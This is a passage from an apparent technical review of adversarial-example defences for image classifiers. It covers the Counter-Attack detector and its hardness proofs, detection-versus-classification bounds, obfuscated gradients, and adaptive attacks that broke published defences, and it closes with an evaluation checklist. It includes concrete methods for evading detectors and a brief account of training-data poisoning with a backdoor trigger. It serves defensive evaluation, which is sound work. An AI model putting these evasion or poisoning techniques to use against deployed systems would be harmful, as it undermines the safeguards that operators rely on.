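| (0.4, 0.4) | no | 0.1 | flags |
| (0.6, 0.6) | yes | 0.1 | flags |
| (0.8, 0.8) | yes | 0.3 | answers "yes" |

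An attacker who starts at (0.4, 0.4) can change the label by moving to (0.6, 0.6), a distance of 0.2, but Counter-Attack flags the result. To get a "yes" accepted, the attacker has to move just past (0.7, 0.7), slightly more than 0.3 away.

### Accepted inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart

An attacker starting from (0.2, 0.2), which Counter-Attack accepts, has to move the input by more than 0.5. In general, an attack on an accepted input has to move it by more than 2ε, which is 0.4 here.

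To see why, suppose Counter-Attack accepts two inputs that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both. Counter-Attack accepts an input only if everything within ε of it has the same label, so the midpoint must have the same label as each input. This is impossible because the two inputs have different labels.

The argument works only if the midpoint is a possible input. In an 8-bit image, the midpoint of two pixel values may fall between two brightness levels, so it has to be rounded. If ε is a whole number of levels and the two images are at most 2ε apart in L∞, the rounded midpoint is still within ε of both. With ε = 8/255, two accepted images with different labels must therefore differ by at least 17 levels in some pixel.

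Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already proved this separation and used it to define robustness for a whole classifier. Under their definition, whenever two inputs are within a given distance of each other, the classifier must give them the same label or refuse to label at least one of them. A classifier satisfies this for distance ε if it labels an input only when it is robust within ε/2 of that input.

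A defender can thus choose between two guarantees against attackers who can change an input by up to 8/255. A threshold of 8/255 protects every input, including those that Counter-Attack would flag even if nobody had altered them. A threshold of 4/255 protects only the inputs that Counter-Attack accepts when unaltered, but it flags fewer unaltered inputs.

The guarantee also holds for other distance measures, though often in a much weaker form. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the RobustBench leaderboard tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 in L∞ and at 0.5 in L2. By Marro and Lombardi's conversion, a check at 0.5 in L2 blocks L∞ attacks only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. A check at 8/255 in L∞ blocks L2 attacks only up to 8/255, about a sixteenth of the leaderboard's L2 radius.

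### Fooling Counter-Attack from a larger radius

An attacker with a radius ε′ larger than ε has to find an x′ within ε′ of x that has a wrong label and no adversarial example of its own within ε. This is an "exists, for all" problem, which Marro and Lombardi prove is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (Theorem 4.3).

The proof again uses a formula R with two lists of variables, a and b, but now each input coordinate encodes one variable from each list.

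| Coordinate | Variable in a | Variable in b |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ¼ | false | false |
| Between ¼ and ½ | false | true |
| Between ½ and ¾ | true | false |
| Between ¾ and 1 | true | true |

The attack starts at (½, …, ½) with radius ε′ = ½, and Counter-Attack checks a smaller radius, such as ε = 0.4. The starting point has label 1, so the attacker needs an input x′ with label 0 that passes the check. The network gives label 1 to every input that has a coordinate of exactly ½. If any coordinate of x′ is between 0.1 and 0.9, the check finds one of these label-1 inputs within its radius and flags x′. The attacker therefore has to put every coordinate of x′ near 0 or 1, and this assigns a value to each variable in a.

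A check of radius 0.4 around such an x′ covers both quarters of the chosen half in every coordinate, so it includes every choice of b. The network gives label 1 when R is true, so x′ passes exactly when R is false for all choices of b.

The table compares the two approaches to defence.

| Defence | Defender's task | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, once | NP-complete |
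| Exact Counter-Attack | NP-hard, for every input | Impossible within ε, Σ₂ᵖ-complete beyond it |

Counter-Attack reverses the difference in worst-case difficulty, but the defender has to solve a hard problem for every user. Accepting an input requires a proof that no adversarial example exists, and proofs take up most of a complete verifier's computing time. The inputs that the system should accept may therefore take the longest to check.

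A defender cannot make attacks equally hard with less computation. If a defence runs in polynomial time, an attacker can quickly check a proposed x′ by running the defence on it, so fooling the defence is in NP. Marro and Lombardi prove more generally that attacking a classifier is at most one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than running it.

Theorem 4.3 is also a worst-case result. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε. In the toy network, an attacker who can change each coordinate of (0.2, 0.2) by 0.6 can reach (0.8, 0.8), where Counter-Attack accepts the wrong label. The attacker only needs to find an input well inside the region with the other label, which takes no clever search.

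### Exact, heuristic and lower-bound checks

An exact check can take hours even on a small network, so a defender may prefer a faster one. A heuristic attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

| Check | Can it flag a robust input? | Can it accept a non-robust input? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | No | No | NP-hard in the worst case |
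| Heuristic attack | No | Yes | Usually seconds or less |
| Certified lower bound | Yes | No | From almost nothing to minutes |

A defence that uses a heuristic attack flags an input only when the attack finds an adversarial example, but the attack can miss one. If the defence uses a lower bound instead, it accepts only inputs that are proven robust, but it may flag some robust inputs because the bound is too loose.

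Both fast versions lose the Σ₂ᵖ-hardness, because the problem of fooling a polynomial-time check is in NP. The lower-bound version still blocks every attack within ε, because its guarantee comes from the proof of robustness. The heuristic version has no guarantee against attacks at any radius.

Leino and colleagues built a lower-bound check into the network itself. They compute a Lipschitz constant for each label's score in advance, and the network answers only if these constants show that no other label can outscore the top one within ε. Since the constants are the same for every input, the check takes almost no extra computation.

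The training method treats refusal as an extra label that is never correct, so training favours networks whose certificates succeed. On MNIST, the resulting classifier was correct and certified on 63% of images at an L2 radius of 1.58. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), methods based on Lipschitz constants have given the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

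A defender can save time by running the three checks in order. First, a heuristic attack flags inputs with an easily found adversarial example. Then a fast certificate accepts the inputs that it can prove robust. Only the remaining inputs need an exact solver. If the solver runs out of time on an input, the system has to flag that input to keep the guarantee. In the tests by Ladner and colleagues, this rule would have flagged up to 14.3% of a classifier's images.

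### Correcting the threshold for a heuristic's errors

A heuristic attack's overestimates would be easy to correct if they were consistent. Counter-Attack needs only the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimates this distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one. The defender could divide the attack's estimate by 1.1 or, equivalently, raise the threshold by 10%.

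If ε is 0.1 and the combined attacks overestimate the distance by 4% on average, which is roughly the figure for MNIST in UG100, the corrected threshold is 0.104.

| True distance | Distance found | Overestimate | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 0.103 | 4% | accepts (wrong) | flags (right) |
| 0.102 | 0.103 | 1% | accepts (right) | flags (wrong) |
| 0.070 | 0.105 | 50% | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) |

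The correction works when the error is close to the average. In the second row, it flags a robust input. The error in the third row is as large as those Carlini and colleagues often found with a single attack. The defender would need a threshold above 0.105 to catch it, and one of 0.15 to catch errors of 50% in general, which would flag many robust inputs.

Marro and Lombardi choose the correction by fitting a line that uses the heuristic distance to predict the true one, based on inputs for which they know both. They can place this line so that a chosen share of the true distances falls below it. If the share is 1%, the corrected estimate is too high on about 1% of inputs, and only those can be wrongly accepted. A higher share causes more missed detections but fewer false alarms.

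The test of the 1% line used images held out from fitting, nine networks for each of two image sets, and both strong and balanced attacks. In 35 of the 36 cases, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the true distances fell below the line, and in the other case 4.1% did. The correction is therefore reliable for ordinary test images, at least those on which the exact solver finished. But an attacker can look for inputs on which the heuristic does unusually badly, and the error rate on ordinary images doesn't limit how often that search succeeds.

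### Flagged inputs

Counter-Attack also flags unaltered inputs that lie within ε of an input with a different label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that every classifier on real-valued inputs has such inputs, unless it gives all inputs the same label. On a line between two inputs with different labels, the label changes somewhere, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. The defender hopes that few genuine inputs lie near these boundaries.

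How many inputs Counter-Attack flags depends on the underlying network. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has adversarial examples within 8/255 of nearly every photograph, so Counter-Attack would flag nearly all of them. To get useful answers, a defender therefore still has to train the network for robustness. Marro and Lombardi describe the method as a complement to such training.

With an exact check, the share of unaltered inputs that the system answers correctly equals the network's robust accuracy, which is the share on which the network is both correct and robust within ε. Based on the exact error rates of Tjeng and colleagues, Counter-Attack would flag about 2.5% of all images despite the network labelling them correctly, for one small digit classifier at ε = 0.1. For a classifier with the same architecture trained for ε = 0.4, it would flag 23%. At the higher rate, a service that handles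 a million images a day would have to send about 230,000 correctly labelled ones to its slower system.

Checks that need less computation change these numbers. If the check uses a lower bound, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs falls to the certified accuracy, which counts only images that the certificate proves robust. If the check uses a heuristic attack, the share equals the accuracy under that attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that this is never lower than the certified accuracy. A heuristic check therefore appears to perform better on unaltered inputs, but some of the inputs it accepts may not be robust.

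An attacker may also want Counter-Attack to flag inputs, which is much easier than getting a wrong label accepted. If the minimal perturbation at x is 10/255 and the threshold is 8/255, moving x by 2/255 towards the nearest adversarial example brings it within 8/255 of a different label, so Counter-Attack flags it. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker would have to move x by more than 16/255.

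Each flag sends work to the slower system, which may be expensive or have limited capacity. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attackers who try to force this fallback. In one version, the attacker adds a few malicious examples to the training data. The network still passes its evaluation, but when an input contains a secret trigger, the certifier cannot prove robustness and the system gives no answer.

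Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points on inputs with the trigger. Existing backdoor defences had little or no effect, even after Lorenz and colleagues adapted them to this attack. The certificates were still valid, so the guarantee against wrong answers held, but the service became nearly useless.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

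Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a classifier reject inputs at most doubles the radius at which it can be robust, if computing time doesn't matter. A classifier that can reject inputs is called a detector. It is robust on x at radius ε if it labels the unaltered x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

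We can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on a possibly altered input x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label of x̂. Otherwise, it searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts and returns that input's label.

If x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x, the search always succeeds, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find another accepted input first, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly too. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect.

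The search may take far too long on a real network, so this doesn't give a practical classifier. It also doesn't rule out defences that rely only on the attacker having limited computation, such as the signature classifier of Garg and colleagues. A fast detector can exist even if the corresponding classifier is slow.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. This is Counter-Attack with its threshold set to half the attacker's radius. Tramèr published the construction two years before Marro and Lombardi named it and analysed how hard it is to fool.

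Tramèr reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. With an exact check at 4/255, it would either reject or correctly label every alteration within 8/255 for the same 79% of photographs. However, it would also answer correctly on only 79% of unaltered photographs.

Certified methods come close to this prediction without an exact check. One certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a separate certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

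### When computing after seeing the input helps more

The doubling limit applies to a fixed model. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender adapts the model to the test inputs before answering. Its theory uses the same rule as Counter-Attack, with a threshold of ε/3. Under its assumptions, transduction with rejection can handle perturbations three times as large as transduction alone, though the procedure may fail to find a suitable model.

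A practical version of this defence reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. The comparison favours the new method, because rejecting an altered photograph counts as a success. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that their hardness result extends to transductive defences, since an attacker has to predict how the model will adapt to the altered inputs.

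On tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, a defender who does extra computation for each query can withstand attackers who defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task where this happens, using cryptographic assumptions. The attackers can submit any input, not only small changes to genuine ones. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) explains that detecting and correcting bad inputs are equivalent for classification because there are few possible labels, but can differ when there are many possible outputs. The 2025 result therefore gives no reason to expect the same advantage for an image classifier.

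### Checking published detectors against the theorem

Tramèr's theorem also gives a way to test claims about detectors. Anyone who reports a robust detector at ε implicitly claims that a robust classifier exists at ε/2, even if it would be slow. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 radius of 2.9. This implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy exists at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

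Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied robust classifiers far better than any known. The detectors were probably weaker than reported, since most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. An exhaustive search could conceivably produce classifiers that good, but a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than a lack of computation does.

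Passing the test is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector, one of the two that passed, had a reported robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255, which is plausible compared with the 79% for classifiers at 4/255. But Marro and Lombardi list it among the defences that attackers later broke.

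## Testing a defence that relies on costly attacks

If a defence is supposed to work by making attacks require too much computation, a reviewer can go beyond Tramèr's theorem to test that claim. The reviewer can first write down the problem the attacker actually has to solve, then look for inputs that the defence's own check gets wrong, and finally compare how much computation the attacker and defender need.

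### Is the attacker's problem the hard one?

The attacker's problem can be very different from the one in a hardness theorem. For example, Counter-Attack flags any input that has an adversarial example within ε, and fooling it from a radius larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. But if the classifier is linear around x, and x lies at distance d from the boundary, the attacker can move x straight across the boundary with a step longer than d + ε. The new input is then more than ε beyond the boundary, so the check finds no adversarial example within ε.

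With d = 0.04 and ε = 0.03, any step longer than 0.07 works. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 in the correct label's lead, and the lead is 0.4. The L∞ distance to the boundary is the lead divided by the sum of the weights, 0.4/10 = 0.04. Lowering every pixel by 0.071 changes the lead to 0.4 − 0.71 = −0.31. The label is now wrong and the boundary is 0.031 away, so Counter-Attack accepts the image. The attack takes one gradient and one multiplication.

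An accepted input with the wrong label must be more than 0.03 beyond the boundary, so no step of 0.07 or less can work. Fooling Counter-Attack on a linear classifier is therefore either impossible or trivial, depending on the attacker's radius. By contrast, in the networks used in the hardness proof, almost every input with the wrong label has a differently labelled neighbour within ε, and finding an exception amounts to solving a formula.

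Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy when the attacker's radius is much larger than ε, but here a radius of 2.4ε is enough. The classifier only has to be linear within about 0.10 of x, which covers the attacker's step and the region the check then searches. If it isn't linear there, the attacker can run PGD with a loss that rewards a large lead for the wrong label, then test the result on a private copy of the check.

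### Does the check fail on some inputs?

If the check is a heuristic attack, an attacker may be able to evade it even with a change no larger than ε. The toy network from earlier sections labels an input "yes" when ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is at least 1. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the attacker wants to change the label of (0.5, 0.5) from "yes" to "no". Moving the input to (−0.05, −0.05), a distance of 0.55, turns both ReLUs off. An exact check would flag the new input, because the original is within 0.6 of it. But if the defender runs PGD starting from the new input, PGD never moves because the gradient there is 0, so the system accepts the wrong label.

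Random starting points help the defender. A search from one random start finds a "yes" input 21% of the time, so searches from ten starts all fail about 9% of the time. But an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly would then need only about 11 attempts on average to succeed.

On a larger network, the attacker can generate many candidates and run the check on each, or build the check into the attack's loss.

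### How much does each side have to compute?

Many defences run a network dozens of times for each input. A gradient attack with 100 steps has to run the defence forwards and backwards 100 times, so making the defence ten times slower also makes the attack ten times slower, and the ratio between them stays the same. In encryption, by contrast, one extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user.

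Suppose a defence takes one second per image and each attack step takes three seconds. A 100-step attack then takes five minutes, and a service that processes a million images a day needs 12 machines. If the defence becomes ten times slower, the attack takes 50 minutes and the service needs 116 machines.

Attackers can also save work by developing their method on a faster version of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. One version took about a second per image, which was too slow for much experimentation. They developed their attack on a faster version and then used the same method on the slow one, reducing its accuracy to 13%.

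Some defenders still count longer attack time as a benefit. In *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024) added a second round of image cleaning partly to slow down adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already rejected this kind of argument in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They do not consider one defence more robust than another if the only difference is that attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

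### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to be robust against attackers with full access to the model, but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they kept attacks from getting useful gradients but didn't remove the adversarial examples. The researchers' attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

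The two main techniques are Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and Expectation over Transformation (EOT). BPDA runs the defence normally on the forward pass, but when computing gradients it replaces any part that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. For example, rounding a pixel has a derivative of 0 almost everywhere, but the rounded value is close to the original, so the attack treats the derivative as 1. EOT handles random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

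| Why gradients fail | Example | Technique | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful derivative | Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of 0s and 1s | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Randomness | Resizing and padding the image at random | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Very long computation | PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

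Two of these defences relied explicitly on how much computation an attack would need. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, called a stronger attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". "PixelDefend" dismissed attacks on the whole defence partly because of the computation they would need. Both papers estimated the computation for one particular method of attack, and attacks that used approximate or averaged gradients avoided it.

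The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues first attacked it with reparameterisation, which searches over the generator's inputs for an adversarial image that the generator can itself produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left such images unchanged, so the attack would have worked, but the real one altered them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

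The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding appeared to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved alone. The defenders had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

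Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- Attacks with one step work better than attacks with many.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than attacks with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not increase the success rate.
- Attacks with no limit on ε still fail on some inputs.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs do not cover every case.

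### A detector with two conflicting tests

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to make attacks difficult by giving the attacker two goals that seemed to conflict. Their detector accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the network's prediction and PGD can change the label within a few steps. Natural images usually pass both tests, because they have adversarial examples nearby but only in rare directions. An ordinary adversarial example fails the noise test. If the attacker pushes it further past the decision boundary to withstand noise, PGD needs too many steps to change its label. Counter-Attack uses the opposite of the PGD test, rejecting images that are easy to attack.

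Yu and colleagues built an adaptive attack that combined four goals in one loss. At an L∞ radius of 0.1 on ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images while rejecting 20% of genuine ones. An earlier detector caught almost none of the adversarial images. The check took about five seconds per genuine image, so a service with a million images a day would need about 58 machines. They described the two criteria as "mutually exclusive", but they showed only that this attack could not satisfy both.

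Tramèr and colleagues satisfied both with a much simpler attack:

1. Run PGD for 100 steps to get an adversarial example x′ that the network labels wrongly with high confidence.
2. Consider the points αx′ + (1 − α)x on the line between the original image and x′.
3. If a point withstands noise but is too far from the boundary, reduce α. If it is close to the boundary but fails the noise test, increase α.
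4. Stop when a point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new x′.

The first version of the attack tried 1,000 values of α, which took several minutes per image and sometimes failed because the right α was below 0.0001. A binary search reaches that precision in 14 checks. The printed description of the search swaps the two updates in the third step. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no adversarial image detected, and to below 1% on ImageNet.

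Tramèr and colleagues had become suspicious of the original evaluation because PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another. Success rates with such losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. The code turned out to omit the step that takes the sign of the gradient, both in the attack and in the detector's own PGD test.

This detector was one of 13 defences in their study, and they broke or substantially weakened all 13. Nearly all the designers had tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but often with loss functions that did not match the attacker's goal. No single attack would have worked on every defence. AutoAttack had been tried on four of them, and it only partly succeeded on two that the custom attacks broke completely.

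### Defences that optimise at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tests nine defences that do extra optimisation for each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 (2/255 in the second row).

| Defence | Running time | Reported | Measured | Network without the defence |
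|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Correcting activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Attacking the input first | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raising the network's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleaning by self-supervision | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning in one gradient step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Cleaning with a detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
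| Restoring natural structure | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The largest gain was from 0% to 33.7%, at 176 times the running time. An adversarially trained network in the same study reached 63.0% with no extra computation.

The third defence is the closest to Counter-Attack, because it runs 20 steps of PGD on every input. However, it changes the input instead of flagging it, so it has no guarantee. Croce and colleagues attacked a copy that ran only five steps, averaging over its randomness, and then used the resulting images against the full defence.

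Several of the original evaluations made the mistake of running AutoAttack on the undefended network and testing the defended one on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which left many of the test images unaltered. With the stabilising layer, accuracy on this test was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2%, below the accuracy of the undefended network, when the test also included the perturbed images from failed attacks.

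The fourth defence pushes each image in the direction that makes the network more confident in its current label. This flattens the gradients but almost never changes the label, so it can't correct a wrong one. An attack that used only the predicted labels got the same 66.6% with and without the defence.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Many recent defences use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. Computing the full gradient through all of these steps used to need too much memory, so researchers attacked these defences with approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the full gradient by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when they needed its gradient. The memory required for gradients no longer grows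 with the number of steps.

DiffPure, a well-known diffusion defence, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Du and colleagues measured 42.8% using exact gradients. A second diffusion defence reached 35.3%, and a defence based on another kind of generative model reached only 6.1%. The diffusion defences kept some robustness, but much of the reported accuracy had come from the difficulty of computing the attack.

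Defences that need a lot of computation are also hard to evaluate fairly. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a diffusion defence against which one attack did no better than random noise. A later attack succeeded, using two A100 graphics processors for two days. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web pages. Running the attack for longer reduced the measured accuracy of one defence by 2.5 percentage points and of another by 15. The sample was only 20 pages, but the 15-point drop suggests that the original attack on that defence had stopped too early.

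Some papers still do not test defences against adaptive attacks. *ATAC* (2025) used adaptive attacks to test its own defence and Test-Time Counterattack. Test-Time Counterattack alters images before classifying them and is unrelated to Counter-Attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tested similar defences only against attackers who did not know a defence was present.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on Counter-Attack itself. This is weak evidence in its favour, since Marro and Lombardi presented it as a proof of concept and an exact check is too slow for most networks in use. The linear example shows how an attack from a larger radius would work.

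### When costly attacks do protect

Unlike the broken defences, an exact check stops every attack within ε. A reviewer therefore only has to verify that the solver handles rounding correctly and that the system flags any input on which the solver times out.

Making an attack slower or less reliable can also help if the attacker has little time or few attempts. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within ten tries, but is almost certain to succeed eventually with unlimited tries. An attack that takes two days is useless against a system that requires a new photograph within a minute.

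*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) measured how a query limit affects an attack without access to a CIFAR-10 network's weights. Without a defence, the average L2 change the attack needed fell from 3.42 after 1,000 queries to 0.41 after 5,000, so a limit of 1,000 would have forced changes about eight times as large. But a query limit does not hinder an attacker who has a copy of the network. Against a defended network, the original attack succeeded 7% of the time, and a version adapted to the defence succeeded 85%. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks are still largely unexplored in this setting, so reported protection may again be too high.

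Extra computation by the defender sometimes directly makes language models more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, on mathematical tasks with the attacker's resources fixed, the attack success rate tended to zero as the model used more computation to answer. This benefit did not carry over well to images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), leading models that used extra computation were still less robust to adversarial images than models with adversarial training.

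Defenders can also fairly object that attacks and defences are held to unequal standards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model, while a defence has to work across many models and attackers. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the ideas behind the 13 defences are worthless. But if a defender claims robustness at a stated radius against attackers with full access, the claim covers every attack within that radius, so one working attack refutes it.

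### Checklist

1. State the distance measure, the radius, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Write down the attacker's problem and compare it with the one in the hardness theorem. For Counter-Attack, try a step slightly longer than d + ε.
3. Find out whether the defence's check is exact. If it isn't, search for wrong labels that it accepts within ε.
4. Measure the same network without the defence.
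5. Attack the whole defence, with exact gradients if possible. Use BPDA where gradients are missing and EOT where there is randomness.
6. Also try attacks that use no gradients, and perturbed images from both successful and failed attacks on the undefended network.
7. Add steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling, and confirm that attacks with a very large radius always succeed.
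8. Compare the cost of one successful attack with the cost of checking a normal day's inputs, including the genuine ones that the defence rejects.
9. Unless there is a proof, treat the measured robust accuracy as an upper limit.
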